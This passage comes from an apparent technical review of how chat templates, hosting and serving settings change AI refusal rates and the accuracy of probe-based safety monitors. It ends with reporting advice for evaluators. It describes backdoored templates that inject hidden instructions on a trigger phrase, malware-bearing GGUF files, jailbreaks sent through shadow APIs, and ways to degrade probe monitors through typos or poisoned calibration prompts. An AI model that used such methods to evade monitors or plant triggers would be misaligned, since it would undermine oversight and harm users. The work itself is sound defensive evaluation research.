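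Choosing a better prompt pair in advance raised the mean AUROC over ten test sets only slightly, from 0.689 to 0.721. With the best pair for each set, chosen after seeing the results, the mean was 0.797. The largest gain was on a test of lying under pressure, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 with the default prompts to 0.697 with prompts about that kind of lie.

A probe trained on a contrast between system prompts may detect the system prompt rather than lies. In tests by von Klinski and colleagues, one such probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when true and false answers followed different system prompts, but 0.438 when both followed the persona prompt. The persona prompt also made the true answer unlikely and contrary to instructions, so the missing difference between system prompts is only one possible cause of the drop. A probe trained with examples in which the system prompt demands a false answer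 had an AUROC of 0.976 on the second test.

Whether a prompt contains an instruction can affect a truth probe more than how the instruction is worded. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on statements plus an instruction to judge them. Their directions were largely different, and the probes trained on bare statements did not transfer reliably to prompts with the instruction, especially for factual statements. Probes trained with differently worded instructions had closely aligned directions.

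### Moving a probe to a newer model

Retraining a probe for every release requires new activations from labelled prompts, so operators would like to reuse the old one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest to train probes for unsafe prompts on four base models, then applied them unchanged to the chat version of each model and to a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Changes in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and from −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless but alarming ones.

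This happened even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. The probe's score depends only on the part of the activation along w, so some of the rotation probably had no effect on the score. The chat models received bare text rather than their normal format, so the experiment shows that a probe can keep working after further training, but not whether it would if the template changed too.

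*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that detect who wrote a text. After chat training, probes from the base model still worked on the tokens of the text itself, but with some exceptions they worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer. That position is normally part of the template, so monitors that use it may need retraining sooner than monitors that read the text's own tokens.

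Thresholds transfer much less reliably. Shire and Kim found that an update at least doubled the false-alarm rate in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved it in one, while the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. Both models received bare text, so the format cannot have caused the increase. The share of harmful prompts the probe caught also rose, from 40% to 79%. In a later update to Mistral's chat model, with the rendered prompt again unchanged, that share fell from 74% to 37%. These two cases resemble the upward and downward shifts in the invented example.

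Real scores don't all move by the same amount. A calculation using only the change in the average harmless score predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of 63 comparisons. Including the change in the spread of the scores raised that share to 90.5%.

Resetting the probe's threshold corrects the false-alarm rate and takes little computation. Shire and Kim did this by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model, which brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases they tried. The same method should work after a template change if the operator renders the stored prompts in the new template. The operator also needs to protect the stored prompts, because when ten of the 1,000 were well-chosen harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful requests.

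The stored prompts also have to resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that curated instructions can differ a good deal from what chatbot users write. Thresholds that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate on an agent benchmark gave 18.67%. That was only 14 cases out of 75, but chance would produce that many just 0.2% of the time. Some thresholds carry over. The prompt-injection probe trained with look-alikes, using a threshold set on familiar applications, stopped 82% of successful attacks in new applications, compared with 38% for a simple text filter.

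### Typos and numerical differences

Small changes to the user's text can also change a probe's readings. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's turn. They then added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, mostly near the end. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of malicious prompts the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

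A new threshold is not enough here, because the errors moved the scores of some malicious prompts much more than others. The position of the error matters a great deal, because a typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. Probes that used the whole message lost at most 0.5 points. They lost more when every second word contained a typo, and one that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points.

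David and colleagues found a remedy that resembles a change of template. They added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, took the reading at the end of that text, and removed it before the model answered. After the probe was retrained for the new position, typos lowered its performance by only 0.6 points. In a small comparison, the activation showed about half as much disturbance when the added text was in a system turn as when it was in the user's turn. This is one of the few direct measurements of how a role label affects an activation that a probe uses, but it doesn't include the probe's accuracy in the two roles.

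Two servers can also produce different activations from the same rendered prompt. They may process different numbers of requests at once or store values with different precision, which changes how results are rounded. Khatri trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested each under other settings. For readings at the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain why a probe gives clearly different results at the prompt in a test and in a product. A difference in the rendered prompt is a more likely cause.

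Probe accuracy changed by up to 2.35 points for readings taken during the answer. Rounding sometimes changed the model's next token, after which the two servers produced different text. By the twentieth token, 12.9% of verdicts had changed where the texts differed, compared with 0.15% where they matched. Khatri used no chat template and tested probes that detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews. Safety monitors must work at low false-alarm rates on harder cases, so differences between servers probably affect them more than these figures suggest.

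## Observations of templates in deployed systems

Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct chat templates in files that use GGUF, a format for models that people run on their own computers. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million of these files in about 180,000 repositories. The number of templates is a poor measure of how often templates are wrong, because the files cover many model families and developers revise templates over time. Different template code can also render the same prompt, so researchers have to compare the rendered prompts to find mismatches.

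### Repackaged models

People who repackage a developer's model usually quantise it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. About 89.5% of the quantised models on Hugging Face are GGUF files. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that an ordinary release keeps its settings in several files beside the weights, while GGUF puts everything in one file. Whoever makes that file determines which template goes into it. They may copy the developer's template, edit it to get around a bug in the software that runs the model, add tool support, or change it by accident.

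The PyPI page for *ggufdoctor*, a program that inspects chat templates, includes a survey of the 400 most downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two per publisher. In September 2026, the program rendered a fixed set of conversations with each repository's template and with the original model's template. It could compare 185 repositories. In 26 of them (14.1%), the two templates produced different prompts for at least one conversation. Weighted by downloads, the share was 26.8%, so the affected repositories were downloaded more than average.

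Twenty of the 26 copies differed in a conversation with tools, and four of those differed only there. Neither ordinary chat nor a safety test without tools would reveal the difference in those four. One of them was Qwen's own GGUF release of Qwen2.5 3B, so even a model's developer can publish two versions of it with different templates.

The survey measures how often prompts differ, but not how much the differences matter. A difference may be an improvement, if the person who made the copy corrected a mistake in the original. Of the other 215 repositories, 71 listed no original model and 59 listed one that was no longer on Hugging Face, so these had no original to compare with. Users of those copies can't easily check the template either.

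A copy can also become outdated when the developer changes the original template. According to version lists from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, Unsloth added an official template update to its copy of Google's Gemma 4 E4B on July 17, 2026, and to its copy of the 12B model a week later. Anyone who downloaded a copy before its update still has the old template unless they have replaced the file. Two people testing Unsloth's Gemma 4 E4B can therefore send the model different prompts even when they enter the same messages.

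### Software that replaces the template

A GGUF file can contain the right template and still run with the wrong one. In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user investigates why many models behave oddly in Ollama, a program for running models locally. The user's copy of Gemma 4 contained the full template, but Hugging Face had sent Ollama a separate 159-byte template. This had places for a system message, a user message and an answer, but no code for tools, images or reasoning settings.

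Another forum member blames the software that converts Hugging Face's templates into Ollama's template language, not the person who made the file. This outsider's diagnosis fits the evidence, because the file itself was intact. The version that Ollama distributes did not seem to have the problem. Ollama renders that version with code written specially for Gemma 4.

Ollama can also replace a template when a user imports a file directly. It compares the file's template with 37 known ones and, if it finds a close match, uses one of 19 templates of its own. Such replacements seem uncommon, since Ollama recognised only one of the ten real templates that ggufdoctor's developer tried.

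Different programs usually render the same template in the same way. The developer compared llama.cpp, a widely used program for running GGUF files, with a renderer set up like Hugging Face's. Their output matched on all seven standard conversations for all 100 popular templates tested. The results can still differ after rendering, because llama.cpp removes a doubled start-of-sequence token that a tester using Hugging Face's software may keep.

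### Token counts from hosted models

Customers of a hosted model can't see the rendered prompt, but the service reports how many tokens it contained. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, used these counts to look for mismatches on OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts. For each endpoint, meaning one model at one address, they computed

d = tokens reported by the service − tokens expected from the official template

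for the same messages. They repeated every call three times. For 44% of the 75 open-weight endpoints, d was not consistently zero.

Wang and colleagues take a constant excess of tokens as a sign that the host has added a hidden system prompt. Only nine endpoints had such an excess, and for five of those it was a single token. The markers for a system turn alone take more than one token, so a stray newline or a doubled start-of-sequence token is a more likely explanation for those five. The rest of the 44%, about two dozen endpoints, reported fewer tokens than expected, counts that varied between identical calls, or irregular differences.

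Even the largest excess, 25 tokens for Llama 3.2 3B, may not be text that the host added to the template. Wang and colleagues excluded the block of dates that Meta's template puts in the system turn from their expected count, because hosts may legitimately omit it. The block and its markers come to 25 tokens, so the host may have applied Meta's template in full.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) compared hosts with each other instead of with the official template. Of 95 endpoints on OpenRouter, 19 billed more input tokens than was usual for the same model and message. Three of the 19 served Llama 3.3 70B and each billed 25 extra tokens, which could again be Meta's date block. If so, the three hosts that looked unusual were the ones following the official template.

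Other cases look more like added text. One endpoint for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model billed 19 extra tokens. The excess fell to one token when Parikh sent a system prompt, which would happen if the customer's prompt replaced a default prompt set by the host. Mistral's own service billed 12 extra tokens for Mistral Small 3.2 whether or not Parikh sent a system prompt.

The table compares the three surveys.

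| Survey | Sample | Compared with | Share that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (ggufdoctor) | 185 repackaged models | the original model's rendered prompt | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues | 75 hosted endpoints | the official template's token count | 44% |
| Parikh | 95 hosted endpoints | the usual token count among hosts | 20% (higher counts only) |

These percentages estimate different things. Token counts miss any change that leaves the length the same, such as swapping one delimiter for another. Parikh's comparison also misses an error that most hosts share. All three surveys count differences that may be harmless. They also don't show how often each template occurs, which an evaluator would need to know to calculate the average effect of accidental mismatches.

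### Separating template faults from other causes

Auditors can also compare a host's answers with those of the original weights. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to commercial hosts and to copies of the models that they ran themselves, and drew several answers from each. For two answers y and y′ to a prompt, let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which both have the same character. The test statistic is

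D = mean k within the host's answers + mean k within the reference answers − 2 × mean k between the two sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, D should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues used pairs of sets from the reference model to estimate how large D could become by chance.

"Model Equality Testing" compared 31 endpoints for four Llama models with Meta's weights at full and half precision, using ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts. It flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both versions, and eleven did. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

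Compressed weights, further training, a watermark, incorrect sampling settings and a different template can all change a model's answers, so a failed test doesn't identify the cause. Wang and colleagues measured how easily the prompt alone can make a host fail. They ran five small models with unchanged weights and compared each model's answers with and without a system message. The 2024 test rejected three of the five models when the system message was a single space. Across three different system messages, it wrongly rejected the model in 10 of 15 cases. RUT, a newer test that also uses text, did so in 8 of 15.

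Heavy compression leads to the same failing verdict as a blank system message. Two models passed both tests when stored in 8 bits, and both failed when stored in 4 bits. An auditor who sees only the verdict can't tell which of the two causes produced it.

Wang and colleagues propose comparing which tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. Their test gave one false rejection in the same 15 cases, so it is better at checking a model's identity. However, this robustness is a drawback for finding template mismatches, because the test doesn't detect many of them.

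Token counts can narrow down the cause of a rejection. Wang and colleagues applied the tests to nine OpenRouter endpoints, five of which reported extra tokens. The 2024 test rejected all five and three of the other four. Added text can't explain those three rejections, although a template change of equal length might.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a more sensitive check, in which the auditor recomputes each token of the host's answer with the reference weights. For two models with about 8 billion parameters, the check could detect 4-bit compression using 100 to 500 tokens of output. But the auditor has to supply a rendered prompt. If the host used a different template, the recomputed probabilities would be wrong, and correct weights could look faulty.

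Hardware is another possible cause. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes repeated checks of Kimi K2 on several hosts in November 2025. Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint indicated a change. In December, the same monitoring system flagged a change at Parasail, another host, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Instability of this kind is not evidence of a template fault.

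The reasoning setting sometimes differs between endpoints serving the same model. Parikh found that DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on at least 99% of calls at 11 of 15 endpoints, on no calls at three, and on 38% of calls at one. The Kimi K2.5 endpoint with the default prompt also answered without reasoning, unlike the other K2.5 endpoints. Its answers resembled those of the older Kimi K2, but so did the other endpoints' answers when Parikh turned their reasoning off, so the reasoning setting can make K2.5 look like K2.

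Parikh identified models from their one-word answers to questions such as "Name a sound". Of 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they advertised. One clear exception was sold as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers resembled Gemma 4's, its output identified it as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Serving the wrong model entirely therefore seems to be rarer on OpenRouter than differences in prompts and settings.

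Which of these causes to check first depends on the symptom. For an unexplained change in a score, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends comparing the test items, output limits, scorer, template and sampling settings. If the output varies under settings that should make it repeatable, it recommends comparing software versions, numerical precision and how the server grouped requests.

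### Hidden text in closed models

Token bills and answers also give some clues about closed models' prompts. Parikh asked models on OpenRouter for today's date without sending a system prompt. The question used 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. The number of extra tokens was the same for every message, and most of them came from a cache, which means that the same text preceded each request. The content of that text is unknown, and either xAI or OpenRouter could have added it.

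Hidden text can change between model versions. The question used only 211 billed tokens on Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Rerunning a script from either version on Grok 4.7 therefore changes about a thousand tokens of hidden text as well as the weights, so a tester can't attribute a difference in refusals to the weights alone.

Some added context does not appear in the billed token count. Four OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 gave the correct date, although the question was billed as only 11 tokens. GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models did not give the correct date, and the question was billed as the same number of tokens. The billed count is therefore only a lower bound on added context, and a model may receive a system prompt even when the request includes none.

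A consumer app or agent tool can add its own instructions and tool descriptions to whatever the API already contains. When Wang and colleagues put instructions from an agent framework in front of their test prompts, two of six open models changed their choice of tools, but none did with a general safety preamble. Results from a bare API may therefore not carry over to an agent built on the same version of the model.

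Products also have filters outside the model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates refusals that the model writes from cases in which the service returns no text or only a safety flag. Of 200 prompts, the service blocked 9.5% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, 3.0% for versions of Claude Opus 4.6, and none for the open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen. Changing the template could have prevented these blocks only if the filter read the rendered prompt.

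*RefusalBench* (2026) estimates that the odds of refusal on biological research prompts were 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through other companies' services. It describes this as an effect of the whole service, including any filters, rather than a measurement of the model weights. Comparisons between a company's app and its API need the same caution, since the two may differ in prompt, filter and model version.

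### Malicious templates

A template can also be wrong because somebody has tampered with it. Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from seven families, using four programs to run them. The altered templates behaved normally until a user's message contained a chosen phrase, and then inserted hidden instructions. On average, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and did not measurably change when it was absent. An ordinary safety test would be very unlikely to include the phrase, so it would not detect the tampering.

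The attacker only needs to publish a copy of the model with an altered template and have people download it, without changing the weights or gaining access to the user's computer. Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag the altered files. Filters that check users' messages can't detect the attacker's instructions either, because the template adds them separately. A high download count does not show that anyone has checked the template, though users often treat it as a sign of safety.

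In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and finding five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. Some had templates with hidden instructions intended to get malware onto users' computers. Fewer people may have been affected, because one person can download a file several times.

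These figures need independent confirmation because they come from a single researcher's blog post, which also promotes a program for detecting such files. The scan may have missed some malicious models, since it can find only the patterns it checks for. Even so, tampering appears to be much rarer than the ordinary differences that ggufdoctor found in 26 of 185 popular repositories.

### Refusals on different hosts

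No published study appears to have sent the same harmful requests to several hosts of one open-weight model and compared the refusal rates. The audits above measured token counts, identity or similarity of text. A host that fails one may refuse more often, less often or equally often.

The closest evidence concerns resold access to mostly closed models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 to customers who can't easily buy access from the developer. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They then sent jailbreak prompts to three of the services and to the official APIs, and a GPT-4o mini judge scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1.

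The scores differed in both directions. With one jailbreak on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through all three shadow services, a substantial difference. With another jailbreak, GPT-5 mini averaged 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one shadow service, a difference too small to mean much.

A lower harmfulness score doesn't necessarily mean more refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on medical exam questions also fell from 84% to about 37% on the same three services. If the services delivered a less capable model, it may have tried to answer the harmful requests but answered badly. Zhang and colleagues' identity test found the right model at all three services, which is consistent with a changed prompt or setting. But the test was wrong in 4% of controlled trials, and the study does not establish the cause. Eleven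 of the 24 endpoints tested failed the identity test, so some of the other differences may come from a different model.

A direct study would be feasible. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) already tabulates agents' false claims about their work by host. It tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B on two hosts each, and kept each run on a single host so that OpenRouter could not switch hosts partway through. The same design would work for harmful requests. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Parikh's audit made 36,918 short calls for $7.20, although full answers and a good judge would cost more.

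Such a study would still have to separate the template's effect from that of the host's other choices. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists safety wrappers, quantisation and context length among the differences between hosts of the same open model. A researcher could run the original weights locally with each host's suspected prompt format and check whether the difference in refusals persists. If it did not, the cause would more likely be a filter, quantisation or some other part of the service.

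## What evaluators record and what they should report

To find out whether a host's template changes refusals, a researcher needs an earlier result to compare with. That result is useful only if the tester recorded what the model received.

### Settings in the test software

Some older benchmark scores for chat models come from prompts with no chat template. In *How is lm-evaluation-harness run for chat and instruct models?*, winddude asked how the Open LLM Leaderboard tested chat models. The reply was that it treated them exactly like other models, to keep the results reproducible. It left out the special tags from the models' fine-tuning, which a later reply called a known limitation. Sending every model the same text may not resemble how anyone uses a chat model.

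*Evaluations with Chat Formats* describes template support in lm-evaluation-harness, the program behind those scores, as still under development on a separate branch. Anyone reusing an old score from the program should therefore check which version produced it.

According to the lm-evaluation-harness guide, the flag that now turns the template on also removes the space the program normally puts between a question and its answer. It also turns solved examples into separate user and assistant turns, unless the tester switches this off. A comparison of scores with and without the flag can therefore measure three changes at once. Refusal tests seldom include solved examples, so the template itself is probably the main difference in those tests.

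The type of endpoint also determines which software renders the prompt. The evaluator's own software renders it for a completion endpoint, while the server renders it for a chat endpoint. Multiple-choice tasks such as MMLU need the probabilities of the answer options, and the program supports these tasks only on completion endpoints. An evaluator who checks a model's accuracy on such tasks and its refusals through a chat endpoint may be using two templates without knowing it.

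The program can help testers document the template. An error log in *Are instruction models evaluated with chat template?* shows the program computing a hash of the template, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes at all. Someone with the open weights, messages, settings and a template that matches the hash can rebuild the prompt. Reporting only the flag is not enough, because the developer may have revised the template since the test.

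A matching hash does not guarantee a matching prompt, however, because settings such as the date also affect what the template produces.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its evaluations in Inspect, another open-source framework. CAISI used language models to search the transcripts for cheating because there were too many to read by hand. A similar search could find some template faults, such as stray markers in answers. But it would miss a wrong delimiter if the transcript stored only the messages and not the tokens made from them.

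### What published guidance asks for

Official guidance on evaluation is recent. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a first draft open for comment in January 2026, states that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. It lists misconfigured chat templates, quantisation and software bugs among the reasons a model may be served in a degraded state. It warns that total scores can hide the problem, and that the risk is greatest when evaluators host a model themselves.

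As a check, the network recommends running a small exploratory set of questions and investigating any large gap from published scores. Its suggested two to five questions are too few for this. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly and a bad template lowers this to 70%. With the bad template, the model would still get at least four out of five questions right 53% of the time.

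A larger set would detect the loss of accuracy but could still miss a drop in refusals, since Llama 2 7B refused much less without its template while its accuracy hardly changed. A refusal test needs its own reference, such as the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests with a template known to be correct.

The guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but much of its advice applies equally well to refusal tests. It calls for full logs of inputs, outputs and the judge's decisions, along with a record of the model version, provider, prompt templates, reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages.

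The network also distinguishes how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. Scoring should always be the same across models, but prompts may differ if the aim is to see what each model can do, so a comparison can be fair even when each model has its own template. If the test is meant to predict behaviour in a product, the prompt format should resemble the product's.

Evaluators who try several prompts should choose between them on one set of questions and report results on another. The same rule would apply to a search for the most damaging template.

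Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends reporting the model version, the temperature (which controls randomness) and any system or user prompts in the input. For a language-model judge, it recommends reporting the judge's version and prompt. It notes that such a judge can make systematic mistakes in tasks such as counting refusals, and recommends human spot checks.

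*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its summary checklist includes the exact model version, the safety mitigations active during testing, the number of runs and any results under alternative conditions. The checklist has no separate item for the chat template, but it calls for an example question and answer. A developer could show the template by printing that example as a rendered prompt.

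### What recent system cards disclose

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety, usually at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives most of its results on harmful requests for two configurations: the API with no system prompt, and the consumer product claude.ai with a nearly final version of its system prompt. The tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmless response and the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

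| Model | Harmless response, API | Harmless response, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 | 98.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46 | 98.79 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Opus 5 gave harmful responses to 3.66% of harmful requests on the API and 1.46% on claude.ai. The configuration also affects which model looks safer. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on the API but worse on claude.ai, and both differences exceed the margins of error.

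The gap was larger in long conversations about child safety, where Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 86% of conversations on the API and 99% on claude.ai. Anthropic advises developers who use the API to add safeguards comparable to its own system prompt if their users may include minors or bad actors.

Anthropic attributes the better results on claude.ai to the safety instructions in the system prompt, but the reasoning setting also differs. The API results combine tests with reasoning on and off, while claude.ai always has it on. If the two settings had equal weight, an API average of 96.34% could combine 98.54% with reasoning and 94.14% without, and the system prompt would then have made no difference. Reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but reporting the two API settings separately would show whether it does.

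API customers can reproduce part of the first configuration by leaving out the system prompt. To reproduce the percentages, they would also need the test requests, the grader and the mix of reasoning settings. The claude.ai results are harder to reproduce because the nearly final prompt used in testing may differ from the released one. Both configurations also leave out safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, such as real-time probes, so neither fully matches what users get.

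OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also gives results for the model without its production safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour is safe enough. However, its tests of behaviour towards users under 18 include the protections for that group. The descriptions of the harmful-request and jailbreak tests do not state the system prompt, so a developer can't tell how closely the prompts resemble those in an app. Customers would also struggle to reproduce the results, because production classifiers may block a request that the model would have answered.

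For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports how results change with the number of attempts, n. The model passes only if all n answers are safe. If each attempt independently had a 99% chance of a safe answer, the model would pass 37% of the time at n = 100. A single average would hide this drop, much as it would hide a low refusal rate under a rarely used template.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests in the coding agent Claude Code and in computer-use settings, run without the additional safeguards used in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. An operator can't work out from this how often the deployed agent would block such requests without knowing how many of the same requests the safeguards would stop.

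A product may even answer with a different model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's apps used Claude Opus 4.8 to answer prompts that Claude Fable 5's safeguards had flagged. Through the API, flagged prompts produced a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on a fallback. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log event, so a tester who read only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

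Developers also make mistakes with their own settings. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected its results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at first gave the wrong effort level for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a business simulation. Neither correction concerned refusals, but each company published a dated note, so readers can see what changed.

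### A reporting list

A useful report lets a reader rebuild the prompt or, if that isn't possible, judge how closely it resembles the prompt in a particular product. Published guidance already supports five items, although it covers some of them only in general terms:

- The system prompt. Without its text, nobody can tell whether the model refused because of its training or because of an instruction. An empty system prompt should be reported as empty, together with any default that the template adds.
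- The reasoning setting. It can change the rendered prompt. The report should also give the output limit, which long reasoning may use up.
- The serving software and host. The report should give the software's version, because some programs replace a model's template with their own. For a hosted model, it should name the endpoint and the date, and say whether filters or fallbacks were active.
- The judge. Besides the judge's version and instructions, the report should include a comparison with human labels for each template, because the judge's errors may differ between templates.
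- The uncertainty. This includes the number of requests, the number of answers to each and a confidence interval.

The evidence on templates suggests several more items, which the guidance does not spell out:

- The rendered prompt with its token numbers. Neither the messages nor the printed text shows exactly what the model received. One complete example for each kind of conversation is enough if the rest follow the same pattern. With a closed model, the tester can report the exact request and the number of input tokens billed.
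- The template's version or hash, with every setting passed to it. This shows whether two tests used the same file, and the settings show what that file produced.
- The position of the system prompt. A model may treat the same text differently in a system turn and in the user's turn.
- The treatment of special tokens in user text. This determines whether users can forge a turn boundary. The tester should check the token numbers in the software that serves the product, because another program may treat the same characters differently.
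- Access to prefill. The report should say who can supply a prefill, since it can defeat otherwise reliable refusals. It should also give the exact ending of the prompt. Hugging Face documents a setting that leaves the last assistant message open for the model to continue, which removes the usual end-of-sequence tokens.

Evaluators need to report further details when they use probes. Devbunova reports the ten layers tested, the scaling of the activations, the number of examples, the numerical precision and the random seed, and has published the code and data. Devbunova also gives the token position as the last token, but does not say whether the prompts had a chat template. The last token would be part of the cue for the answer if the prompts had Llama 3.1's template, and part of the question if they had no template. Readers have to check the code to find out which one the probe used.

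A better description would name the token, for example "the final newline token of the assistant header", and give its position counted from the end. If the probe sets off an alarm, the report should also give the threshold, the prompts used to set it and the template used to render them.

### Combining results from several templates

A product may use several templates at once, for example in a chat window, an agent and an older app. In the invented example below, a model's refusal rate on harmful requests depends on the template.

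| Template | Share of traffic | Refusal rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 99% | 69.3 points |
| B | 20% | 97% | 19.4 points |
| C | 10% | 80% | 8.0 points |

If p(t) is the share of traffic and R(t) the refusal rate for template t, the overall rate is

Σ p(t) × R(t) = 0.7 × 99% + 0.2 × 97% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.7%

The lowest refusal rate is 80%, for template C. Testing only template A would suggest that 1% of harmful requests get past the model, but the true figure across all templates is 3.3%. Template C carries a tenth of the traffic but accounts for 2.0 of those 3.3 points, about 61% of the failures. Fixing template C would therefore prevent more failures than any improvement to A, but evaluators couldn't tell this from the overall rate alone.

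The weights should be shares of harmful requests, which may differ from shares of all traffic. If people with harmful requests discovered that template C was weaker and sent 30% of those requests through it, with the rest split between A and B in the same proportion as before, the overall refusal rate would fall to 93.0% even though the model and templates hadn't changed. This is a good reason to publish the refusal rate for each template, so that readers can apply their own weights.

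Testing templates in proportion to their traffic gives too little information about rare ones. Of 520 requests, only 52 would use template C, and its measured refusal rate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 520 requests for each template, the margin for C would be about 3.4 points. The evaluator can sample each template equally and weight the results by traffic afterwards.

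### What zero failures can show

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is q and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 520 requests in AdvBench, q is about 0.0057. An evaluator who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. The common shortcut 3 ÷ n gives almost the same answer.

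If many of the 520 requests were so similar that together they gave only as much information as 100 independent requests, the limit would be about 3%. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, answered under the same sampling settings. It doesn't cover someone who sends each request many times and keeps the worst answer.

The result also doesn't measure failures under a template that the evaluator did not test. Llama 3 8B, for example, passed AdvBench with its own template but failed without one. If 90% of a product's harmful requests used the tested template and the other 10% used an untested one, the overall failure rate could be as high as 10.5%, mostly because every request in the untested template might fail.

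### Cost and the number of variants

Testing every template on a full benchmark can be expensive, especially with long reasoning or human labels. But an evaluator can compare templates without running the model, by rendering a fixed set of conversations with each one and checking whether the token IDs match. This takes almost no compute. Templates that produce the same tokens for every kind of conversation in use can share one test.

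Where templates differ, a short pilot can reveal large problems. With 50 harmful requests, a template with a 20% failure rate would produce about ten failures, while one with a 1% rate would usually produce none or one. Small differences take many more requests to detect. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between refusal rates of 99% and 97%, an evaluator would need about 760 requests per template. Sending the same requests under both templates can lower that number.

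No evaluator can test every possible template, because operators can write any system prompt and change any line of the template code. An evaluator can instead sample from the prompts that a product or group of products uses. If 59 deployments chosen at random all passed an accurate test, the evaluator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of deployments would fail it. Fifty-nine variants invented by the tester would not support the same conclusion, because they are not a random sample of real deployments.

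Random sampling can still miss a rare but serious fault, so the evaluator should add the cases most likely to cause problems. These include a missing template, a missing system prompt, each reasoning setting, and a conversation with tools. The report should keep their results separate from those of the random sample, because deliberately chosen difficult cases would distort the average.

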